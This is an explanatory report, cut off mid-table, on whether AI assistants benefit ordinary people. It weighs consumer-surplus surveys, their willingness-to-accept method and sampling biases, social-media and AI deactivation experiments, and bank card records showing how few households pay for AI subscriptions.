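# Do AI assistants transfer wealth to ordinary people? The evidence on consumer value, subscription prices and pay

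## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that people use to write, look things up, get practical advice or work with code and data. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each has a free version, usually with limits on use, and paid subscriptions. About 56% of US adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) by late 2025, according to the adoption figures in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), *What is Generative AI Worth?*. Using card records covering 174 million consumers, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found that only 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major service in April 2026, nearly all on plans of $30 a month or less.

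Some economists and investors conclude that ordinary people benefit most from AI assistants. They argue that assistants cost users little or nothing, and that because several companies make similar products, none can charge much. The makers therefore keep a small part of the value and the rest goes to users, which almost anyone can become. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this reasoning to all technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that creators capture about 2% of the value of what they make and the other 98% flows to society. In a Wall Street Journal article, partly reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid, against roughly $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.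 Their team has since raised the yearly figure to $172 billion.

Others think almost nothing reaches the public. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, wrote that trillions of dollars in spending had raised interest rates and created hardly any jobs. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had underrated the construction jobs and basically ignored the benefits to consumers, public finances and the wider economy.

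### Wealth, income and welfare

Krugman and Smith are partly counting different things. Wealth is what a household owns, less what it owes. Income is what it receives over a year, mostly from pay but also from returns on what it owns. Welfare, as economists use the word here, is the value people get from the things they use, whether or not they pay for them.

An assistant can raise one of these without changing the others. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Smith (2026) wrote in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* that almost all of the employees it had hired over the previous few years now had tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who used the free version of Claude to contest a parking fine got none of that wealth, but she did get help that she might otherwise have paid for or gone without. Nearly all the evidence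 for the claim concerns gains like hers, which are real but can't be spent, so "transfer of wealth" is a loose name for them.

Economists measure such a gain as consumer surplus, the value a buyer gets from a product beyond the price. A person's surplus from a month's access is *v* − *p*, where *v* is the most she would pay (her willingness to pay) and *p* is the price. Someone who would pay up to $50 and pays $20 has a surplus of $30. A free user who would pay at most $5 has a surplus of $5.

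Researchers can also measure the same quantity through willingness to accept, the least a person would take as payment for giving up something she already has. This amount is already net of the price because, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, a person who gives up a paid product also stops paying for it. The subscriber above should therefore ask for about $30 a month, not $50. In practice, people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would offer to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that gap and prefer willingness to accept because their respondents already had access. The choice is defensible, but it probably yields a larger number than asking what respondents would pay.

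Producer surplus is what a company receives beyond the cost of supplying the product. It is smaller than revenue because companies have to pay for the computing behind every answer. So comparing $97 billion of consumer surplus with $7 billion of revenue, if anything, overstates what the makers kept that year. The comparison also leaves out the later profits that investors expect, which buyers of Anthropic's shares were paying for.

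Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. The labour share is the share of output paid to workers rather than owners. If a firm's workers each produce $50 of value an hour and earn $30, the labour share is 60%. If AI then raises output to $55 an hour and the firm raises pay to $30.25, pass-through is 5% and the labour share falls to 55%, even though the workers earn slightly more.

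### Who counts as ordinary

Suppose nine users value an assistant at $5 a month and a tenth, who runs a business on it, values it at $500. The mean is $54.50, which is far from any user's value, and the median, or middle value, is $5. A claim about ordinary people is about the median, but national totals in the billions come from multiplying the mean by the number of users.

Real valuations are skewed in this way. The mean in Stanford's March 2026 survey was more than ten times the median, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interprets as a sign that a small number of users get much more value than others.

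The median user also benefits more than the median adult. If 44% of adults use no generative AI and get no direct benefit from it, the median adult ranks only about a tenth of the way up from the bottom when users are ordered by benefit, among people who would hardly miss it.

### What innovators have kept in the past

Andreessen's 2% comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 he estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the gains from new technology since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a plain-language summary from NBER, the research organisation that published his paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the estimate as "around 3%". 2.2% is the better figure, though the difference hardly matters to the argument.

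Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that innovators captured 7% of the social gain in the first year, and that this extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea and better products arrived. If an innovation is worth $100 a year to society, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After ten years the innovator has collected about $31 out of $1,000, and that share keeps falling for as long as the innovation stays useful.

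There are good reasons to expect AI assistants to follow this pattern. Nordhaus saw some evidence that computing and software firms kept even less of the surplus than other firms, since imitators were quick and information is easy to copy. Egan and colleagues found that paying customers are sensitive to price and increasingly treat the main assistants as substitutes. The researchers expect consumers to capture a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

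Still, 2.2% is an average over the whole non-farm business sector, which covers very different cases. New knowledge in weather forecasting is public and benefits everyone, whereas drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of what their products are worth. AI might end up closer to the drug companies. Barr (2026) described how that could happen in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve. In his scenario, which he did not present as a forecast, data and computing power favour large firms and AI speeds up the building of better AI, so a leader's advantage may keep growing. The card records suggest the opposite so far, but they end in April 2026.

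Investors have been wrong before about how much of the gains from innovation firms can keep. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of computing, software and telecommunications firms rose by about $6 trillion. In Nordhaus's example, a rise of that size made sense if the firms' owners could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. His own estimates supported a rise of about $400 billion. Investors who value Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion must expect either enormous total gains or a share well above the historical one, and they could be wrong in the same way.

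A more serious problem is that Nordhaus's estimate compares innovators with everyone else, including other companies and their shareholders. Tholen and Westwood (2026), in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, date the separation of wages from productivity to the 1970s, within the period Nordhaus studied. Innovators kept very little in those decades, yet pay still fell behind productivity. Tholen and Westwood distinguish "zero-sum" productivity, whose gains go to the owners of capital, from "positive-sum" productivity, whose gains workers share, and argue that institutions and policy determine which one occurs. Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a case in which firms cut costs by adopting AI, the workers it displaces earn less, and the fees for the AI go abroad. In that case, a displaced worker could benefit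 from a cheap AI assistant and still be worse off overall.

### How gains could reach people

Cheap access is the most direct way AI assistants could transfer wealth to ordinary people. Researchers can test this by asking people what access is worth to them or by observing what they pay. In *The Participation Economy*, OpenAI concedes that widespread access alone will not create widespread economic opportunity, and warns of a "conversion gap" between people and firms that can turn AI into useful work and those that cannot.

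The second channel is higher pay. Andreessen argues that markets pay workers according to what they add to output, so technology raises wages. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that gains on single tasks are large but do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages. Economists who examined Danish payroll records found no detectable effect of AI on earnings. Payroll data are well suited to testing the wage claim if researchers can tell who uses AI.

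A worker may also keep the time that an assistant saves, by stopping earlier or working at an easier pace. But a manager who sees the work finished early has a reason to ask for more. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for employers raising a worker's target after the worker shows that more can be done. This does not affect time saved on tasks at home, where there is no manager. Time diaries and workplace observation can show whether workers keep the time they save.

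People who never use an AI assistant can still gain if firms that save money with AI cut their prices. Andreessen counts every fall in price as a pay raise for everyone who buys the product. AI can also raise household costs. Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, written for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, list higher electricity bills from data centres, software that raises the price of travel, and more convincing fraud. The best place to look for the net effect is in accounts for whole sectors, which separate wages, profits and prices.

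The last channel, owning shares in the companies that profit, is narrow. According to Barr's figures, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. Anthropic has proposed to widen the channel a little with a Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) welcomes the plan and calculates that the fund and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children would together equal roughly two days of total US pay.

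### A worked example

A hypothetical worker earns $30 an hour and pays $20 a month for an assistant that is worth $50 a month to her at home, so her consumer surplus is $30 a month. The assistant also saves her one hour a week at work, or about 4.3 hours a month. That time is worth about $130 a month at her wage, but who gets the $130 depends on her employer.

| What happens at work | Her surplus from access | Value of time she keeps | Extra pay | Employer's gain |
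|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her target stays the same | $30 | $130 | $0 | $0 |
| Her target rises to fill the hour | $30 | $0 | $0 | $130 |
| Her target rises, and her pay rises by 5% of the time's value | $30 | $0 | $6.50 | $123.50 |

If her target stays the same, she is $160 a month better off, provided she can really use the hour, since an idle hour at a desk is worth less to her than an hour at home. If the target rises, she is left with $30. The 5% pay rise adds $6.50, less than a third of her subscription, and brings her to $36.50. Her employer may not keep the rest, because competition could force it to cut prices, and she might then get back a few cents as a customer.

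In every row, the maker of the assistant collects $20 of the $180 of value, about 11%, and has to pay its costs out of that. The worker's share ranges from about a sixth to nearly nine tenths. So even if AI companies keep only a small part of the value they create, that doesn't show how much of it the worker gets.

The table also depends on the assumption that the $50 comes entirely from use at home. If $15 of it comes from help at home and $35 from the relief of getting through her work sooner, then adding $130 for the saved hour counts that relief twice.

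Her valuation is even harder to interpret if her employer raises her target to include the extra output. Losing the assistant would then mean working an unpaid hour each week or missing the target, so she might demand well over $100 to give it up for a month, even though she would be no better off at work than before the assistant existed. That amount measures how much she would lose by giving up access now, which can be far more than she gained by getting it.

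Both problems affect the real surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about giving up all AI tools for a month. In March 2026, 48.6% of their respondents used such tools for work, and these respondents placed a higher value on access. Anyone who adds a national total built from these answers to a separate estimate of pay rises or saved working hours will count some of the same benefit twice. Nobody can work out how much from the answers, because each respondent gave a single yes or no that covered both home and work.

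## Surveys of what people would need to be paid to give up AI

The best-known estimates of what AI assistants are worth to the public come from those yes-or-no answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected usable answers from 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The total of $172 billion a year is based on the March 2026 answers, and most of it comes from a minority of users who would turn down hundreds of dollars to give up AI.

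### From one question to a national total

Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers set quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. They asked the remaining respondents whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

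Each person saw only one offer, so earlier offers could not influence the answer. One answer shows only whether that person values a month's access at more or less than the offer. But about 270 people answered at each of the seven amounts, so the share who refused each amount shows how valuations vary across users. If 35% refuse $50, then about 35% of users value access at more than $50.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers with a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number:

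share who accept *p* dollars = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln *p*)))

Here ln *p* is the natural logarithm of the offer, and α and β are chosen to make the curve fit the answers best. Because of the logarithm, raising the offer from $10 to $20 multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor as raising it from $100 to $200. The slope β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer.

The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. At that offer, α + β ln *p* equals zero, so the median is exp(−α/β).

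Calculating the mean valuation requires the whole refusal curve, because the mean equals the area under it. Suppose there are only two users, one who would refuse anything up to $10 and one who would refuse anything up to $30. Both refuse offers up to $10, and half of them refuse offers from $10 to $30, so the area is $10 + ½ × $20 = $20, which is also their average valuation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the area under their fitted curve only up to $500, the highest sum they had offered, which in effect counted anyone who would refuse $500 as valuing access at exactly $500.

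The national total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. For March 2026 that is $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12, or $172.3 billion. To estimate the number of users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 by the 56% adoption rate from a separate survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. The total therefore leaves out older users.

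### The estimates so far

| Period | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | – | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | – | – | $183 billion |

Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) published the earliest total, $97 billion, in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, show the calculation as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. The July 2025 estimate of $116 billion uses the same $98, so the increase reflects only a larger count of users.

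The $98 may come from 2025 rather than 2024. Collis dates the survey behind it to the end of 2024, but his slides show 50.6% of users refusing to give up AI for $3 and 46.5% refusing for $7, which puts the median a little above $3. That is close to the $3.39 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for July 2025, and well above the $0.52 median they report for a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024. Most likely, the $97 billion combines a 2025 valuation with a 2024 count of users. If so, it probably overstates what AI was worth to Americans in 2024.

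The reported growth since then has a similar problem. The highest offer in the slides is $400. If straight lines join the seven refusal shares, the area under them up to $400 is about $98, which matches the published mean. The March 2026 mean also includes the part of the curve between $400 and $500, which adds about $18. If the older mean stopped at $400, most of the reported $26.50 rise comes from measuring a longer piece of the curve. The median, which does not depend on the cut-off, rose a great deal.

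How much the median rose by 2026 is uncertain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 2025 figure as $3.39 in their results table and $2.27 in their text. The increase is therefore either a little over threefold or fivefold. They put user growth between the two surveys at 21%, but the user counts in their table give 17%. Neither discrepancy affects the totals, which use the mean and the table's user counts.

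In their July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion, 58% above a year earlier. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came entirely from new users, and the number of users must have grown by more than 6% in those four months. The average may have fallen because late adopters use AI less than early ones, although the fall could also be noise.

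Caoui (2025) estimated consumer surplus from people's choices between answers from two randomly chosen AI models. The estimated surplus per user rose by 38% to 54% between 2024 and 2025, or $37.40 to $52.90 a month. The choices are good evidence that the products improved. The dollar amounts equal 38% and 54% of $98, so they appear to be based on the Stanford mean and are probably not fully independent of it.

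### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the March 2026 curve. If *m* is the median, the share of users who refuse an offer of *p* dollars is 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^β). With a median of $11.48 and a cut-off at $500, the area under this curve equals the published mean of $124.50 only if β is about 0.41. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report β, but in their regression each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the offer raised acceptance by 8.7 percentage points on average, which corresponds to a β of about 0.42.

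A slope of 0.41 is very flat, so doubling the offer raises the odds of acceptance by only a third. On this curve, 27% of users would give up every AI tool for a month for $1, and 17.5% would refuse $500. The next table shows how much of the mean comes from each part of the curve. Its figures are recalculated from the published mean and median and do not appear in the paper.

| Part of the curve | Users still refusing at the top of the range | Amount added to the mean | Share of the mean |
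|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 44% | $10.80 | 9% |
| $20 to $100 | 29% | $27.70 | 22% |
| $100 to $200 | 24% | $26.00 | 21% |
| $200 to $500 | 17.5% | $60.10 | 48% |

About 69% of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $100. Grouped by person, the 17.5% of users who would refuse $500 account for about $88 of the $124.50 mean, or 70%. The half of users below the median, about 58 million people, account for less than 1%. They value AI at about $2.20 a month on average, and together they receive roughly $1.5 billion of the $172 billion a year.

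The fitted curve also seems too high at the top end of the price range. It implies that 17.5% of respondents would refuse $500, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% did. About 270 people received that offer, so chance alone could move the figure by around four percentage points in either direction, which isn't quite enough to explain the difference. If only the top end of the curve is wrong, the estimates change little, since a straight line from 24% at $200 to 12% at $500 would lower the mean by about $7 and the total by about $9 billion.

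The cut-off matters much more. When β is below 1, the area under a curve of this kind grows without limit as the cut-off rises, so the cut-off largely determines the mean. On the same curve, a $200 cut-off gives a total of $89 billion a year and a $1,000 cut-off gives $279 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 limit conservative because it ignores any value above that amount. That is correct if everyone who refused $500 values access at $500 or more. But some people may refuse any offer on principle, or because they don't believe it is real. If 5% of respondents did so, they could add up to $25 to the mean and $35 billion to the total. The researchers checked that people were reading the questions, and fewer than 0.3% failed, but this check would not detect people who refused on principle.

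Multiplying the median by the number of users and by 12 gives about $15.9 billion a year. That would be the total if every user valued access as the middle user does, but it isn't an estimate of the actual total because it ignores the people who benefit most. It is only slightly more than $14.2 billion, the figure Brynjolfsson and colleagues use for the AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. They treat that figure as an upper limit on US revenue and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. If the mean is roughly right, this conclusion holds by a wide margin for users as a group, though the middle user gains only about $138 a year.

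### Who values access most

Valuations vary more with frequency of use than with anything else in the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that regular users' median valuation is $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users', after allowing for age, income, education and the other characteristics they recorded. The categories are loose, since respondents chose between using AI once or twice, occasionally or regularly. In March 2026, 44% chose "regularly".

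Asian respondents' median valuation was $19.40 higher than white respondents', and men's was $9.40 higher than women's. Respondents who used AI for work asked for $9.10 more. Older respondents asked for about $6 more per standard deviation of age, although younger adults are more likely to buy subscriptions. People who used AI for technical help, looking things up, practical advice or self-expression valued it more, while using it for writing or making images made no clear difference.

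Paid subscribers' valuation was only $2.90 higher than that of free users who used AI equally often. The small difference is less surprising given that the valuation is already net of the subscription price, and that subscribers differ from free users mainly in using AI more.

Income made little difference to valuations, and having a college degree or living in a rural area made no clear difference. Richer people can usually afford to hold out for more money, so dollar valuations tend to exaggerate how much they benefit, but that distortion seems small here. Income also isn't the main reason the gains are so unequal. Valuations didn't depend on which assistant people used or how many, which suggests that users see the products as similar.

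### Hypothetical answers and online samples

No one in the survey had to stop using AI, and no one received the money. People may not think hard about hypothetical questions, and they may answer differently when the choice is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this hypothetical bias is a concern, but argue that it is probably about the same in each survey, so changes over time are more informative than levels. That argument supports their finding that valuations rose, at least if the offers stayed comparable, but does little to support their finding that consumers gain far more than companies earn, which depends on the level.

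It is unclear whether the survey estimates are too high. Collis notes that Facebook valuations from experiments with real payments were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. Someone can easily accept $20 in a survey and then hesitate when the account is about to close. If the same held for AI, the total would be several times larger, but a result for Facebook is weak evidence about AI.

The AI surveys did not use an incentive-compatible design, in which some choices have real consequences, so it is in people's interest to answer truthfully. Some of the same researchers used this design with 53,083 Facebook users in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers behind the AI surveys leave a check against actual behaviour to future work.

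The sample may also be unrepresentative. People who answer surveys online for money spend more time with computers than most people do, and the quotas did not cover education or how heavily people used AI. About 56% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among US adults. A quarter had a paid subscription, whereas Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of consumers were paying. The gap is partly because the survey also counted subscriptions paid for by employers, but it is still very wide.

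Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from other data, which prevents them from counting too many users. But if the users they surveyed are keener than the rest, both the mean and the median would be too high, because valuations depend so strongly on frequency of use. There may also be some bias in the opposite direction, because people who complete surveys for a few dollars might accept a low price for giving up AI.

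### Paying for access and being paid to lose it

The anonymous blog post *What AI is actually worth* sharply reduces the Stanford estimate because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay for it. It cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell, which found that people asked for about seven times as much on average across many goods. Dividing $124.50 a month by about seven gives about $17, for a total of about $24 billion a year.

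Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same review. Their measure suits estimates of what users would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow. The claim that AI has transferred wealth to ordinary people concerns what they gained when it arrived, so what they would have paid to get it is at least as relevant. The gain is below the survey's figure by an unknown amount, because a ratio averaged over very different goods may not apply to a chatbot.

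The blog's other corrections are weaker. It suggests halving the estimate because people could use a search engine or ask a colleague instead. But respondents who agreed to give up AI would still have had both, so their answers already allow for those alternatives. The author's best estimate after four corrections is $25 billion, even though the ratio of seven alone brings the total down to $24 billion. The suggested range of $5 billion to $60 billion better reflects what the argument can support.

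Other omissions may make the estimates too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that generative AI is now built into search results and customer service, and that respondents may not have thought of those uses when they named chatbots as what they would give up.

### When everyone else has it

A respondent who gives up AI for a month does so while classmates, colleagues and competitors keep theirs. Part of the payment she asks for may therefore make up for falling behind them. That loss is real to her, but avoiding it isn't a benefit of AI's existence, because she wouldn't fall behind in this way if nobody had AI.

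Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, set out the problem formally. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value a person gets from using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of not using it. The usual measure of consumer surplus compares the two while holding everyone else's use fixed:

individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − price − *u*(0, *X*)

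To find out whether a person is better off because the product exists, one has to compare her life now with a world in which nobody has it:

surplus from the product's existence = *u*(1, *X*) − price − *u*(0, 0)

They set *u*(0, 0), the value to a person when no one has the assistant, to zero. A student might value having a free assistant at −$5 because she mildly dislikes depending on it, but lose $40 worth of standing if she were the only one without it. She would ask for $35 to give it up, and a survey would record that as a $35 surplus, although she would be $5 better off if no one had it.

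The researchers tested this on social media with more than 1,000 American college students and real payments. On average, active users wanted $55 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. They wanted less, $39 and $37, when the other participating students at their university would also be paid to deactivate. When the researchers asked about a shutdown covering all participants, including the users themselves, many no longer wanted compensation. The average user would have paid $24 to have all participants leave TikTok and $6 to have them leave Instagram.

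So a survey like Stanford's would have reported a large consumer surplus from a product that the average user in the experiment wished did not exist. The experiment has weaknesses too. Participants were told that the mass deactivation would happen only if enough students signed up, and they put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%. Only about half of the students who started the surveys chose to take part. But the same method found a positive surplus for map apps even when everyone would lose them, so the method itself is unlikely to create negative values.

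AI assistants could resemble either case. Help with a recipe or a rash is, like a map, just as useful when nobody else has it. Help with homework or a job application is partly a way to keep up with others. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of use in experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, under different assumptions about how many other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred had their answer carried out, which gave all the parents a reason to answer honestly.

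Parents offered $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of extra use by other teenagers. Their offers rose by more than 60% as use rose from 20% to 80%, so at 80% use, at least three eighths of what parents would pay came from the additional use by others. The researchers tested whether parents were simply inferring that a popular product must be good, and found little sign of it. Parents who learned that unrestricted AI had lowered students' later scores in quantitative reasoning by nearly 20% became more pessimistic about its effects but offered almost the same amount. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not heard about the lower scores.

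These results concern schoolwork, where grades are partly a ranking, and a premium plan for which the free version is a close substitute, so they can't be applied directly to the $172 billion. They do show that some of the demand for AI is defensive, and that it responds very little to information about harm. A worker whose target has risen because of AI would also give a partly defensive answer to the Stanford question. Nobody seems to have asked adult users of AI assistants what they would want if everyone gave them up together, so the amount to deduct from the $172 billion is unknown.

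### Paying people to stop

In at least one experiment, people took real money to stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. They randomly assigned about half to abstain for 14 days and paid them $80 if they complied. The others abstained for one day and received $5.71. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Of those in the 14-day group who finished the study, about 81% complied fully.

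The experiment was designed to study well-being, not to put a value on access. Everyone was offered the same $40, so it can't produce a curve like Stanford's. It doesn't give a refusal rate either. The researchers screened 7,900 people and report that 2,895 were willing to accept the payment, but they don't say how many of the rest had already failed other requirements, such as using Chrome.

Still, a payment of $40 a week is about $173 a month, and on the reconstructed March 2026 Stanford curve a quarter of users would refuse that much. Those users account for nearly nine tenths of the $172 billion. Zhao and colleagues' participants therefore come from the other three quarters, which include the median user, although the participants used AI more than most.

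Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person and reported more social support. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change measurably. The study didn't measure how much they got done in those hours, so it could have missed a loss of convenience or output.

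If users don't notice that an assistant is replacing conversations they would have enjoyed, they won't subtract that loss when they name a price, and the survey would overstate how much better off they are. The effect on loneliness was small, though, and 42% of the people who abstained wrote that their social lives had changed little or not at all. One participant in five also dropped out, with more dropouts in the one-day group, which makes a small difference harder to trust. The loneliness result supports only a modest deduction from the survey's figures for ordinary users.

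The experiment is also relevant to the length of time used in the Stanford question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about one month and multiplied by 12. They argue that this may understate the value of a year's access, because people might want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. Someone can put off a tax question for a month, but not much longer. But over a year, people can also find other ways to get things done, and the habit may fade.

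Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the habit of using AI fades. Two weeks after the experiment ended and everyone could use AI again, the people who had abstained for 14 days reported spending clearly less time on it than the control group. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Their ChatGPT account records also showed less use, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If part of what people want to be paid for is the trouble of breaking a habit, they would need less to give up AI for a year than for 12 separate months.

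## Payment records: who buys a subscription

Payment records show what people bought, so they avoid the hypothetical choices that weaken the surveys. In payment records from the first half of 2026, about 2% to 3% of American households or consumers paid for an AI service. Surveys from the same months found several times as many subscribers. The gap is too large to be noise, so at least one kind of evidence must be misleading.

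### What the banks found

About 3% of Bank of America's customer households were paying for AI services in early 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The median payer spent $20 in February. About 60% spent $20 a month or less, and 7% spent more than $100. The researchers searched card payments and electronic bank transfers for the names of AI companies and left out corporate cards.

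In the bank's report, the median amount spent rose 10.4%, and the number of paying households was 38% above its 2024 average. New England Public Media (2026) reported from this data that 10% more households were paying than a year earlier, which looks like a misreading of the 10.4% figure.

The most recent bank figures come from the *Consumer Health Check* (2026), a regular report by PNC, another large US bank, on its customers' spending. In May 2026, 2.2% of PNC's households were paying for generative AI, and they spent $31 a month on average, up from $22 two years earlier. PNC attributes the increase to people holding several subscriptions, upgrading to more expensive plans or buying extra usage.

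PNC's data show faster growth than Bank of America's. PNC's share was about 0.3% in early 2024, then rose from 0.8% to 2% in the year to early 2026. If Bank of America's 3% is 38% above its 2024 average, then about 2.2% of its households were already paying in 2024, several times PNC's share at the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that Bank of America counts more products. Its definition of AI services includes AI features inside broader applications, some of which people were buying before they had heard of ChatGPT. PNC's lower figure is probably the better guide to assistant subscriptions.

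Bank of America has not published a newer household share. Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026), released in September, groups AI with magazines, newspapers and audiobooks. That category made up 7% of subscription spending but was growing faster than any other, by 61% a year among the youngest adults.

### Income, age and how long people stay

PNC divides its customers into three equal groups by income. The share of households paying in each was:

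| Income group | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Middle third | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Higher third | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The higher-income third therefore makes up about 59% of payers and the lower-income third about 13%. PNC writes that growth has been more pronounced among higher-income households, which is true in percentage points. But all three groups grew by about the same factor, and the higher-income third's share of payers was also 59% a year earlier.

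Bank of America also found that households earning more than $125,000 were the most likely to pay. A third set of card records shows a flatter pattern. According to *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, a note from Consumer Edge, which sells spending data, between 2.4% and 3.7% of cardholders in each income band below $150,000 paid in early 2026, compared with about 5% of those above it.

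The evidence on age is less clear. Bank of America found that people born after 1988 were more likely to pay than older generations. In PNC's May figures, 3.4% of Generation X (born between the mid-1960s and about 1980) paid, compared with 3.2% of Millennials and 2.9% of Generation Z. Only baby boomers were clearly behind, at 1%. PNC follows a fixed cohort of customers, which probably leaves out many young people who recently opened an account. Both banks may also miss young users whose parents pay.

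PNC's subscribers had been paying for 6.7 months in a row on average in March 2026, PNC reported in April.

CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives the average length of a subscription as about seven months, but this is how long current subscribers had been paying so far, and most of them had joined recently. If the number of subscribers grows steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year and nobody cancels, the average subscription is about 13 months old. At that growth rate, an average of 6.7 months fits a cancellation rate of about 7% a month. That is roughly in line with a survey by Recon Analytics (2026), a market-research firm, in which 71% of ChatGPT's paying users stayed for six months, which means about 5.5% left each month. In February, PNC had put the average at 7.5 months, and a rush of new subscribers could explain the drop to 6.7 months.

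### OpenAI's own count

In December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one weekly user in twelve pays. The subscriber total includes business plans, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Business Insider's report of the briefing. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals.

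February's figure of 50 million covered only consumers, so comparing it with the total overstates the growth. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, and 900 million weekly users overall. Including business users brings February's paying total to about 59 million, so the number of paying users has grown by about 70%, and their share of weekly users has risen from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

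Cheaper plans probably account for part of the increase. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that OpenAI expected an $8 plan with advertising to bring in most of its new subscribers in 2026. OpenAI was behind that forecast unless the December total was well above 100 million.

Growth has also varied between countries. According to Edwards (2025), Deutsche Bank analysts found in October 2025 that ChatGPT subscriptions had flattened in Europe, although more Europeans were paying for ChatGPT than for Disney Plus.

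### Why surveys find more subscribers than banks do

In the March 2026 Stanford survey, 25.5% of AI users had a paid subscription, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If 56% of adults use AI, about 14% of adults have a paid subscription. A different estimate of the share who use AI changes this little. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of adults said they use chatbots, which would give 13%.

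Two commercial surveys found similar or higher shares. Recon Analytics estimates that about 23% of ChatGPT's American users pay for it. In Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* (2026), 22% of consumers in homes with internet access used a paid version of an AI tool, up from 15% in late 2024.

| Source | Period | Group | Share with a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | May 2026 | Customer households | 2.2% |
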